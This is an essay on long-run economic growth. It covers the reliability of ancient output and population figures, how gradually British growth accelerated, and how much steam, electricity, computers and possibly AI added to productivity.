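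Counting remains can mislead because old ones disappear and some ways of life leave more behind than others. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's post, doubts that the method can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they make, which is when it would be most useful. Garfinkel himself saw about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are nearly useless for telling gradual acceleration from a single jump.

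Genetic studies estimate when today's mutations arose, and populations were probably expanding in periods that produced many of them. One study that Newberry cites finds that farming made populations grow five times as fast as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. The Daily Star's *Bronze Bloom* reports that researchers at Fudan University found instead that the major expansions in Africa, Europe and the Americas may have begun before farming.

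Another commenter pointed out a deeper problem to Garfinkel. Geneticists estimate the effective population size, which measures genetic diversity and is far smaller than the number of people alive. For humans it is often put at around 10,000. If one tribe with better crops wipes out another and fills its land, the total population can rise while the effective population falls. Garfinkel had hoped that the two would tend to grow together but conceded that they probably don't. It is therefore best to ignore the genetic data when measuring growth rates.

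That leaves written counts, and China has the longest run of them. When the demographer John Durand graded an earlier set of world estimates from A to D, he gave no figure before 1750 a grade above C, except some of those for China. Most got a D, which meant that the figure rested only on an assumed rate of growth. Christiano thinks the Chinese series is the only one that can serve as evidence on its own.

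China's population counts were imperfect. Even in the 1970s, Garfinkel recalls, estimates of its population at the time differed by up to 15%. The population also swung widely. In the figures Kremer quotes, it fell from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, during the Mongol conquests, and from 160 million to 140 million between 1600 and 1650, as the Ming dynasty collapsed. Swings that large make it difficult to see whether the underlying growth rate was rising, and people who look at the same series disagree.

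### What a factor of 1.5 does

De Long's figures without new goods put world output at $68.65 billion in the year 1 and $217.64 billion in 1500. The average doubling time follows:

217.64 / 68.65 = 3.17

ln 3.17 = 1.154

1.154 / 1,499 years = 0.00077, or 0.077% a year

T = 0.693 / 0.00077 = 900 years

If output in the year 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, or $103 billion, it grew only 2.11-fold by 1500, and the doubling time becomes 1,390 years. If output was two-thirds of the estimate, the doubling time is 670 years.

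If the figure at one end of a period of N years is wrong by a factor of k, the growth rate is off by ln k / N. Here the error is 0.027 percentage points a year, about a third of the growth rate. The same mistake in the figure for 1950 would shift the growth rate for 1950 to 2000 by 0.8 points out of 3.9, and the doubling time would still be between 15 and 22 years.

A factor of 1.5 is not pessimistic, since Maddison's estimate for the year 1 is higher than De Long's by that factor. HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, gives an error margin of 75% either way for population in that year.

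The year 1 also ends the period before it, so an error there changes both doubling times in opposite directions:

| Output in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times lower ($46 billion) | 1,980 years | 670 years |
| De Long's figure ($69 billion) | 1,770 | 900 |
| 1.5 times higher ($103 billion) | 1,610 | 1,390 |
| Twice as high ($137 billion) | 1,510 | 2,260 |

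De Long's estimate of output in the year 1 implies that growth was twice as fast after that year as before it. If output that year was 1.5 times his estimate, most of that acceleration disappears, and if it was twice his estimate, growth slowed down.

The same is true of population figures. Kremer defends the idea of a long-run trend by noting that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, well before industry. But he uses the lowest estimate for the year 1. The next table starts from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, then follows three of the series that the U.S. Census Bureau lists, including those of the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben and the United Nations.

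| Series | Population in year 1 | Population in 1500 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 425 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| Biraben | 255 million | 460 million | 1,670 | 1,760 |
| United Nations (1999) | 300 million | 500 million | 1,610 | 2,030 |

Only the atlas shows population growth speeding up. Estimates of the starting population in 10,000 BCE also vary, from 1 million to 10 million, and a higher figure would make early growth slower. But with the United Nations figures, even a starting population of 10 million would only make the two doubling times equal.

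Christiano finds gradual acceleration more plausible than Garfinkel does, but he provisionally accepted that the data from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to support it. He thinks this removes one piece of evidence for acceleration without weakening the rest.

### Which claims survive

Growth was far slower before 1500 than after 1800, and no plausible error in the figures could change that. If output had doubled every 92 years between the years 1 and 1500, as it did from 1800 to 1850, it would have grown 80,000-fold. De Long's figure for 1500 would then imply that the whole world produced $2.7 million in the year 1, enough to support fewer than 7,000 people at $400 each.

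We can also be fairly sure that average growth was slower still before farming. Even if population rose from only 1,000 people 200,000 years ago to as many as 10 million in 10,000 BCE, it grew by an average of just 0.005% a year. Over the next ten thousand years it grew at least five times as fast, according to all the published estimates. It is less certain that farming caused the speedup, given the radiocarbon finding that forager populations grew as fast as farming ones.

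The centuries from 1500 to 1800 are an intermediate case. Garfinkel has doubts about the data but is confident that the world grew much more in those three centuries than in the three before, though how much more is unclear. HYDE's margin of error for population in 1700 is 25% either way. If De Long's estimate of output in 1700 were off by up to that much, the doubling time for 1500 to 1700 could be anywhere from 180 to 570 years, instead of 260. The fifteenfold fall in the doubling time since then could therefore be anywhere from tenfold to thirtyfold.

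The data can't establish whether growth sped up, held steady or slowed between 10,000 BCE and 1500, or in which centuries most of it happened. Roodman tested how much such errors matter to his hyperbolic model by raising all the figures in line with HYDE's margins of error and then lowering them. The scale effect moved only from 0.55 to 0.62 or 0.49. But his data run up to 2019, so they include the Industrial Revolution, the one acceleration that nobody doubts. A positive scale effect over the whole period could therefore appear even if growth did not accelerate between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

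## How suddenly did growth speed up in Britain, where the records are best?

Britain's total output took about a century to double in the early 1700s and about 29 years by the 1840s. Growth sped up in several steps over more than a hundred years, and productivity had probably begun to rise in the 1600s, long before the first factories. The evidence is far better than for the world as a whole because historians have estimated England's output year by year from records of wages, rents, farms and village populations that go back to the thirteenth century.

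### Adding up output or adding up incomes

Historians can estimate a country's output by adding up what people produced or by adding up what they earned. With perfect records the two totals would be equal, because whatever a buyer pays goes to somebody as wages, rent or profit.

In *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues add up production for England until 1700 and for Great Britain after that. For livestock farming, for example, they estimate how many animals there were and how much milk, meat and wool each one yielded. The records have gaps, including what they call a "statistical Dark Age" in farming from 1493 to 1553. They find that output per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. In a 2010 draft, they put its growth at 0.20% a year up to 1700 and 0.48% from then until 1870.

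Growth before 1700 was uneven. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) divided the series into periods and fitted a constant growth rate to each. Output per person grew by 0.03% a year until 1663, apart from a jump of 36% at the Black Death. From 1663 it grew by 0.84% a year, which added another 36% by 1700. These two episodes account for most of the doubling.

England's total output did not grow for more than two centuries. Multiplying output per person by population gives £28.7 million in the early 1300s and £25.8 million in the 1550s, both in 1700 prices.

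Gregory Clark instead adds up incomes from wages, land rents and returns on capital. He also infers productivity from incomes, because if workers, landlords and owners of capital all earn more from the same inputs, the economy must be producing more with them. By this measure, England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark also finds that incomes during the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier.

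Part of the disagreement is about how many days people worked. A builder who earns the same daily wage in 1750 as in 1450 but works more days has a higher annual income, and Broadberry and colleagues suggest this as one way to reconcile the two approaches. Clark assumes 300 working days a year throughout. Other researchers estimate that the working year shortened sharply after the Black Death, recovered by the early 1600s and then kept lengthening, although these estimates are controversial too.

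Medieval rents are the other weak point. Clark's 2010 index of land rents falls by 32% between 1250 and 1500, while his 2016 index rises by 45%. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also reports an error in his 2010 productivity series, since corrected, that made productivity appear to drop by about a fifth around 1550. Broadberry's series is therefore the safer guide to output. But the two sides agree more than these results suggest, since Clark also sees income per person starting to grow slowly around 1600.

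### How the take-off became gradual

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow argued that industrialising countries "take off" within a few decades. The standard British figures, published by the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole in 1962, seemed to support him. They showed growth rising sharply in the last two decades of the eighteenth century and staying high after 1800.

Harley's review of Deane and Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* explains how little information their eighteenth-century index contained. Farming and services made up nearly three-quarters of it in 1700, and Deane and Cole mostly assumed that both grew in line with population. For manufacturing industries that traded abroad, they used the value of imports and exports. They then explained faster growth by population and trade, which was close to circular reasoning. Their chapters on individual industries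 also suggested slower growth than the index did. Textile output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while manufacturing in the index more than doubled.

Harley and Nicholas Crafts rebuilt the estimates in the 1980s, taking care not to treat a few fast-growing industries as typical. Cotton output grew more than twentyfold between 1770 and 1815, but cotton was a small part of industry, and most other industries grew by between 40% and 200%. In 1982 Harley estimated that output per person grew by 0.33% a year from 1770 to 1815 and by 0.86% a year from 1815 to 1841. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, points out that Deane and Cole had also used an unsuitable price index to correct for inflation in the early nineteenth century.

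The next table uses Crafts's comparison of old and new estimates of total output growth. The new estimates rely on Broadberry's series, which grows slightly more slowly from 1800 to 1830 than Crafts and Harley's.

| Period | Based on Deane and Cole | Current estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 1.1% a year (doubling in 63 years) | 1.2% (59 years) |
| 1800 to 1830 | 2.7% (26 years) | 1.6% (43 years) |
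| 1830 to 1860 | 2.5% (28 years) | 2.4%, to 1856 (29 years) |

In the old figures, the doubling time more than halves around 1800 and then stays about the same. In the current figures, it falls almost as far, but in two steps. The revision changed the productivity estimates even more. Between 1800 and 1830, total factor productivity grew by 1.3% a year in the old figures and by 0.19% in the current ones.

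The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that such statistics miss much of what changed, including better goods, new services and small firms that left few records. The economist Peter Temin argued in 1997 that improvement extended beyond cotton and iron, because Britain exported pottery, silverware, soap and many other manufactures that it would have imported if only those two industries had improved. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of British trade in which a growing population and limited farmland forced the country to import food and pay for it with many kinds of manufactures, whether or not the industries making them had improved.

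Berg and Hudson have a point, since Nordhaus found the same problem when he measured the price of light. But unmeasured improvements would support the idea of a sudden take-off only if they were concentrated in a few decades around 1800. Temin's argument is about how many industries improved, which is a separate question from how fast the whole economy grew.

In 2014 Crafts conceded that Britain had been more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed. Its industrial workforce must therefore have grown more slowly afterwards than he had thought, and output per industrial worker must have grown faster. These changes left the overall growth rates much as they were, and *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021) still describes a gradual acceleration.

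### What the plague reveals about productivity

Wages are a poor guide to productivity in a Malthusian economy, since they also rise when a plague kills workers. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore estimate how much of each change in wages came from population and count the rest as productivity. Their simplest model has one equation for the wage:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

W is the real daily wage, A is total factor productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponent α determines how strongly crowding lowers the wage. In logarithms, this becomes

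log W = constant + log A − α · log L

so anyone who knows α can work out productivity from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for these centuries.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the plague, which killed people for reasons that had little to do with wages or technology. The rise in wages that followed therefore shows the effect of population alone. They compare the 1340s with the 1360s and get α = 0.70. They skip the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at their level before the plague.

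If the population falls by 32%, their estimate of the plague's effect, and productivity stays the same, wages should rise by about 31%, since 0.68^(−0.70) ≈ 1.31. If wages rise by more than that, productivity has grown.

Between 1300 and 1600, changes in England's population explain almost all of the changes in wages. The population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Between 1450 and 1600 it recovered, and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so workers could not have become more productive over that period. Later in the seventeenth century, wages began to rise without a fall in population.

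The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income, as Malthus described. This response is weak. Doubling real incomes adds only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade, so the effect of a plague takes more than a century to fade by half. This helps explain how some preindustrial societies stayed prosperous for generations. Because population growth pushes incomes back towards subsistence so weakly, productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double wages.

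The estimated growth of productivity, in percent per decade, depends on the version of the model:

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. In that version, productivity grows fast enough to double every 350 years between 1600 and 1800, and every 140 years after 1810. Its estimate of productivity is 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500, whereas Clark finds almost no change.

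This seems to conflict with Crafts and Mills, who find that output per person took off only in 1663, but population growth can explain most of the gap. The population grew by about 0.5% a year from 1600 to 1650. With α at 0.54, its value in the full model, that would have cut income per person by about 0.27% a year, more than cancelling productivity growth of 0.2%. After 1650 the population stopped growing for half a century, so incomes could rise.

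The date of 1600 is less certain than it sounds. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance before 1680. The evidence for 1600 is stronger in the fuller versions. Bouscasse and colleagues also fixed the second change at 1810 in advance and assumed constant average growth between changes, so their results can't show whether productivity growth sped up abruptly around 1810 or gradually over the decades before. In a 2023 draft, they estimated that productivity grew by 3% a decade from 1600 to 1760 and by 6% a decade from 1770.

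An estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 also doesn't rule out very slow growth. Kremer's population figures imply that productivity grew by 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, and Bouscasse and colleagues find that their data are consistent with this rate. At that rate, productivity would have risen by only 15% between 1250 and 1600. Britain's records, though the best in the world, are therefore consistent with both stagnation and the slow early growth that a hyperbolic trend would predict.

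The method also assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay workers as serfdom disappeared, some of the resulting rise in wages would appear in the estimates as productivity growth. The results change little with other wage series or with Broadberry's population figures. Allowing for a longer working year raises the estimates slightly, to 3% and 6% a decade. But the main wage and early population series both come from Clark, so this is more a better analysis of his data than an independent check on it.

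Other evidence also suggests that change began early. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that recessions tended to become smaller after about 1670 as the economy grew more varied. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) measures scientific and practical knowledge in English publications and finds that both grew slowly after 1700 and much faster from the middle of the century.

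### When land stopped holding growth back

The last two rows of the productivity table differ mainly after 1810, where productivity growth drops from 16% a decade to 5%. The only change is that land matters less and less after 1760. To see why this makes such a difference, write the growth of output as

output growth = productivity growth + β · capital growth + (1 − α − β) · labour growth

Here α, β and 1 − α − β are the weights of land, capital and labour. Land doesn't appear because its quantity is fixed. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight was 0.54 before 1760 and the other two were 0.23 each, so doubling both labour and capital would have raised output by 38%. By 1860 land's weight had fallen to 0.29, and the same doubling would have raised output by 64%.

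We can apply these weights to Crafts's figures for 1830 to 1856, when capital grew by 3.00% a year and hours worked by 1.15%:

Weights before 1760: 0.23 × 3.00 + 0.23 × 1.15 = 0.95% a year

Weights in 1860: 0.35 × 3.00 + 0.36 × 1.15 = 1.46% a year

The difference is about half a percentage point a year, as much as productivity growth contributed. Extra workers and machines had become more useful because a shortage of land held them back less.

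Energy is the main reason. Most power for work used to come from animals, which needed pasture, and from people, who needed food, while firewood needed forests. England and Wales used about eleven times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and 92% of it came from coal. Without coal, energy use would have risen by only 72%. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, but mostly as heat, which could not be turned into motion on a large scale without the steam engine.

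The evidence that land mattered less comes from rents. In this model the rent on an acre is α·Y/Z, where Y is total output, so if α stays the same, rents rise in proportion to output. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and wages and the stock of capital rose too. With α unchanged, rents should have more than tripled, but they rose only modestly. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes them as close to flat. The simplest explanation is that producers needed less land for each unit of output.

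Flat rents don't show how this happened. Imported grain and cotton also let England feed and clothe more people without using more English land. Bouscasse and colleagues don't model coal or trade separately, so I would be careful about crediting the whole change to steam.

The split between land and productivity also depends on how we define productivity. An engine that replaces a team of horses and their pasture would ordinarily be called a new technology, and in the simpler versions of the model it counts as productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration in output to the loosening of an old limit, land, without making the acceleration itself any smaller. Since land's weight can't fall below zero, an economy can escape that limit only once.

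### British doubling times

Crafts gives growth rates for total output that convert as follows:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 to 1760 | 0.67% | 103 years |
| 1760 to 1780 | 0.85% | 82 |
| 1780 to 1800 | 1.48% | 47 |
| 1800 to 1830 | 1.62% | 43 |
| 1830 to 1856 | 2.36% | 29 |
| 1856 to 1873 | 2.38% | 29 |
| 1873 to 1913 | 1.86% | 37 |

The doubling time fell by a factor of 3.5 in a little over a century. The biggest step came around 1780, where Crafts and Mills also put the break in their series for total output. In that series, output grew by 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 and by 2.04% a year from then until 1913, so it doubled every 116 years before the break and every 34 years after it. However, they chose their break dates by eye, and a growth rate that rises to a peak of 2.27% in 1857 and then declines fits the later period better than a constant rate.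 Some of the growth after 1477 was also recovery from the plague, since the population didn't regain its 1340s level until the early 1600s.

Output per person followed a different path, according to the same study:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 (excluding the Black Death) | 0.03% | about 2,300 years |
| 1663 to 1707 | 0.84% | 83 |
| 1707 to 1822 | 0.27% | 257 |
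| 1822 to 1913 | 1.03% | 67 |

The first doubling time is very uncertain, because the margin of error for the growth rate runs from zero to 0.06% a year. The later ones are more reliable, and they don't fall steadily. Output per person grew three times as fast in the late seventeenth century as over the next hundred years, when a growing population absorbed most of the gains. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity rose. Growth in total output therefore sped up around 1780, but growth in output per person didn't speed up until the 1820s.

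### Why the world sped up later

In De Long's estimates that exclude new goods, world output was doubling every 45 years in the second half of the nineteenth century. Britain had reached about the same pace in the 1780s and 1790s, some 85 years earlier.

The main reason for the delay is that Britain's economy was a small part of the world's. In Maddison's figures, the United Kingdom produced about 3% of world output in 1700, 5% in 1820 and 9% in 1870. British growth rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year, but with Britain at 5% of world output, this added only 0.05 × 1.44, or 0.07 percentage points, to world growth. That would have shortened the world's doubling time from 123 years, at its eighteenth-century growth rate of 0.56%, to 109.

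The world economy's doubling time could not fall much further until other countries industrialised, which took a long time. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States followed Britain during the nineteenth century, and Japan and Russia began towards its end. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, did not grow quickly until the second half of the twentieth century.

If each country's growth jumped from 0.5% to 2.5% a year when it industrialized, but countries industrialized at different dates, world growth would still rise gradually. World output would double every 116 years when countries producing 5% of it had switched, every 63 years at 30%, every 41 years at 60%, and every 28 years once every country had switched. A smooth rise in world growth after 1800 is therefore weak evidence that a larger world economy caused faster growth.

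Late starters could also grow faster than Britain ever had, by copying richer countries. West German output per hour worked rose from 70% of the British level in 1950 to 112% in 1973, according to Crafts. British output doubled every 21 years in that period, its fastest growth on record. With so many countries catching up at once, world output doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 1970.

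## How much growth did steam, electricity and computers each add?

Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, even though growth jumped about a decade after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. At its peak, between 1850 and 1870, steam added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. Electricity and computers each added more, yet output per person in the United States, where both spread early, has kept growing at about 2% a year since the 1870s.

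### How growth accounting credits a technology

Growth accounting splits an economy's growth into the contributions of its inputs and counts whatever is left over as productivity. To apply it to a single technology, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, treats the technology as a separate kind of capital. In simplified form:

contribution = income share × growth of the technology's capital per worker

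\+ output share × productivity growth in supplying the technology

\+ spillovers

The income share is the fraction of national income that owners earn from the equipment. In a competitive market, an engine earns its owner roughly what it adds to output. So if engines earn 2% of national income, 10% more engines would raise output by about 0.2%. The next term covers engines getting cheaper or better. Spillovers are gains that nobody pays the engine's maker or owner for, such as a better factory layout that the engine makes possible.

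Take the steam engines in British factories and mines between 1870 and 1910. They earned 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year:

0.022 × 3.9 = 0.09 percentage points a year

Over the same forty years, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. For the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end, that was a saving of £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP:

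1.84 / 40 = 0.05 percentage points a year

Together they add 0.14 percentage points to growth, excluding spillovers. A technology can therefore improve very quickly and still add little to growth while its share of the economy is small.

These are gross figures. A mill owner who couldn't buy a steam engine might have bought a water wheel, but growth accounting credits steam with everything the engine did, including the work the wheel would have done. Crafts warns that his method doesn't measure how much faster the economy grew because of the technology.

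### Steam

Watt's steam engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, compared with 30 for the older Newcomen engines, but water power was still cheaper for most users. In 1800 Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam power and 120,000 of water power, and steam didn't catch up until about 1830. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) cites an estimate by the historian G. N. von Tunzelmann that national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

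The next table shows how many percentage points a year steam added to the growth of output per worker. The totals come from *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version of the 2003 paper, and include steamships from 1850 on.

| Period | Engines in factories and mines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800 to 1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
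| 1830 to 1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850 to 1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 1870 to 1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830 (Crafts 2020, *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*), and steam supplied about a fifteenth of that growth. Between 1830 and 1860, output per worker grew by 0.92% a year, and steam supplied roughly a quarter of the growth.

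One reason for the delay is that steam power didn't get cheaper for a long time. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers then learned to build boilers that could safely hold steam at high pressure, which cut coal use to 5 lb per horsepower-hour by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 lb by the early twentieth. The annual cost of a horsepower fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

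Steam's contribution therefore peaked nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent, and more than half of the peak came from railways. British output was then doubling every 29 years. Subtracting steam's 0.41 percentage points from the growth rate would lengthen that to 35 years. Growth had risen by about 1.7 points since the early eighteenth century, and steam's peak contribution accounts for a quarter of that rise.

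Spillovers are unlikely to make up the rest before 1850. Inventors had designed the famous textile machines for other kinds of power, and cities such as Manchester had grown up around canals before the railways came. As an upper limit, Crafts considers crediting steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which would add 0.22 percentage points a year. He thinks spillovers may have mattered more after 1850, when better engines and cheaper transport let industry concentrate in larger centres.

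A more serious omission is that Crafts gives steam no credit for easing the land shortage. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this easing added about half a percentage point to annual growth by mid-century. Crediting steam with even half of that would more than double Crafts's estimate of its contribution from 1830 to 1850, though imports and coal burned for heat also helped ease the shortage.

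### Electricity

Thomas Edison began distributing electricity in New York in 1882. Around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, who used them to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

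David argued that factories had to change before electricity could help them much. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors mostly used them to turn sections of the same shafts, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy but left the building and the order of work unchanged.

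The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could also place machines in the order in which materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

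Few owners did this before the 1920s, because tearing down a factory that still worked was unprofitable, and power from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

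Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 cut off the supply of cheap European labour, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Firms hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and these labour-market changes, rather than to technology alone.

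Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 points a year to US growth from 1899 to 1929, and 0.98 points in the 1920s. Most of the 1920s figure comes from spillovers. Industries that switched faster to unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, also had larger productivity gains. David and Wright used this pattern to estimate that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing productivity growth. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so Crafts adds 0.3 × 2.4, or about 0.7 points. Without the spillovers, electricity would have contributed only 0.3 points a year in the 1920s, its best decade.

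The spillover estimate may be too high if the industries that electrified also improved their hiring, since some of the measured effect may have come from that. It could also be too low, because it excludes any spillovers outside manufacturing, for example in offices and shops.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why anyone expected more so soon. He uses estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, in which computers, software and communications equipment already added 0.68 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, which is more than steam ever added.

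The main reason is that computing equipment already earned 3.3% of business income in those years, whereas steam engines had earned 0.1% of British income before 1800. Computers also got cheaper much faster than steam power did. Part of the gap comes from better measurement, since US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that without this adjustment, computers' contribution before 1995 would be about 0.2 points lower, which would make it similar to electricity's between 1899 and 1929.

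| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1800 to 1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1850 to 1870 | 0.41 |
| Electricity (United States) | 1899 to 1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919 to 1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers (United States) | 1974 to 1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991 to 1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996 to 2001 | 1.79 |

The electricity figures measure the contribution to total output, while the others measure the contribution to output per worker or per hour. This makes electricity's contribution look slightly larger. Only the electricity figures include spillovers.

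Output per hour in US business grew by 1.54% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001. The contribution of computers rose by 0.92 percentage points, which accounts for the whole acceleration of 0.89 points. The faster rate, if sustained, would cut the doubling time of output per hour from 45 years to 29.

Growth in output per hour had slowed to 0.8% a year by 2012–2017, according to Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. At that rate, output per hour takes 87 years to double.

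### The 2% line

US output per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years and rising about twentyfold in total. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones on this period. Edison's experiments with electric light were only beginning in the 1870s, and petrol engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all followed. The Great Depression is a clear dip in the growth record, but it is hard to find a point where any of these inventions permanently raised the trend.

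Electricity added 0.4 percentage points more to annual growth in output per person in the 1920s than over 1899 to 1929 as a whole, but everything else added 0.3 points less, so growth hardly changed. It was 2.1% a year in the 1920s and 2.0% over the whole period. We worked out these growth rates from Crafts's figures, which give electricity's contribution both in percentage points and as a share of growth.

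### Did new technologies raise growth or stop it falling?

This record may mean that general-purpose technologies keep growth going without making it faster. If AI follows the same pattern, growth at the frontier should continue at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones grants that AI is in some sense "simply the latest" of these technologies, though he also thinks a case can be made that this time is different.

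The opposing argument is that growth accounting misses much of what a technology does. An electric motor appears in the accounts as electrical equipment, but refrigerators and radios, which depend on electricity, appear as the products of other industries. A technology's share of the economy can also shrink because it succeeds in making things cheaper. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Coyle (2026) points out in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* that generating electricity is now only about 2% of UK GDP, yet Britain would lose far more than 2% of its output without it.

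This is a good objection to Crafts's figures but a weak one to the 2% line, because GDP already includes refrigerators and radios, whichever technology gets the credit. Counting follow-on inventions would raise electricity's share of the 2% but not the total. However, measured growth is too low when price indexes miss improvements, as they did with light. Correcting for this would show an acceleration only if the indexes missed more in recent decades than before.

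A better argument is that growth would have slowed without new technologies. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, finds that US growth since the 1950s has depended partly on people spending more years in education and on a rising rate of investment in new ideas, neither of which can rise forever. If so, each new technology raised growth above what it would have been, and growth stayed steady because some sources faded as others arrived. The 1920s figures fit this, since electricity's contribution rose while the rest fell. But they would look the same if electrical equipment had merely displaced other investment, so they can't show which explanation is right.

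On either account, we should not expect a typical general-purpose technology to raise the long-run growth rate. The accounts differ in what they imply for an unusually large one. If growth has been steady because new technologies happened to add about as much as older sources lost, a bigger or faster technology could push growth well above 2%. Computers did something like this for a few years. The record is too short to rule out a larger effect, because it covers only two or three general-purpose technologies since the 1870s and one frontier economy.

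*Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts 2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution, more than steam, was "the ‘invention of a new method of invention’", which sped up technological progress in the long run. AI might be another such method, because it can make research more productive. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (Batten 2026) lists others since the Industrial Revolution, including the industrial research laboratory and the computer. US output per person kept growing at about 2% a year through both, so a new method of invention doesn't guarantee faster growth.

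### Crafts on AI, and the evidence since

Crafts expected AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, for reasons quoted in the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021). Rich countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets, computers had already raised productivity faster than earlier technologies, and machine-learning systems are designed to improve over time. He thought AI could end the recent productivity slowdown, which is a much smaller claim than that it would push growth above any previous rate. Kishtainy reaches much the same view in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), published in the IMF's magazine.

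Bontadini and colleagues have since applied Crafts's method to AI. They expect AI to add more than steam did because it improves things that are already a large part of the economy. Software production is about 4% of GDP in some countries, a share that steam-engine production reached only in the 1860s, a century after the technology began. All investment in knowledge, including research, design and marketing, is 10 to 15% of GDP.

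Bontadini and colleagues also argue that AI is already visible in US productivity, but this is less convincing. Software contributed 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0% annual growth in output per hour between 2017 and 2024. That figure counts all software, most of which wasn't AI, and software had also contributed half of growth between 2012 and 2017, before modern language models existed. Growth and software's contribution both more than doubled between the two periods, but Bontadini and colleagues accept that linking this increase firmly to AI would take further research.

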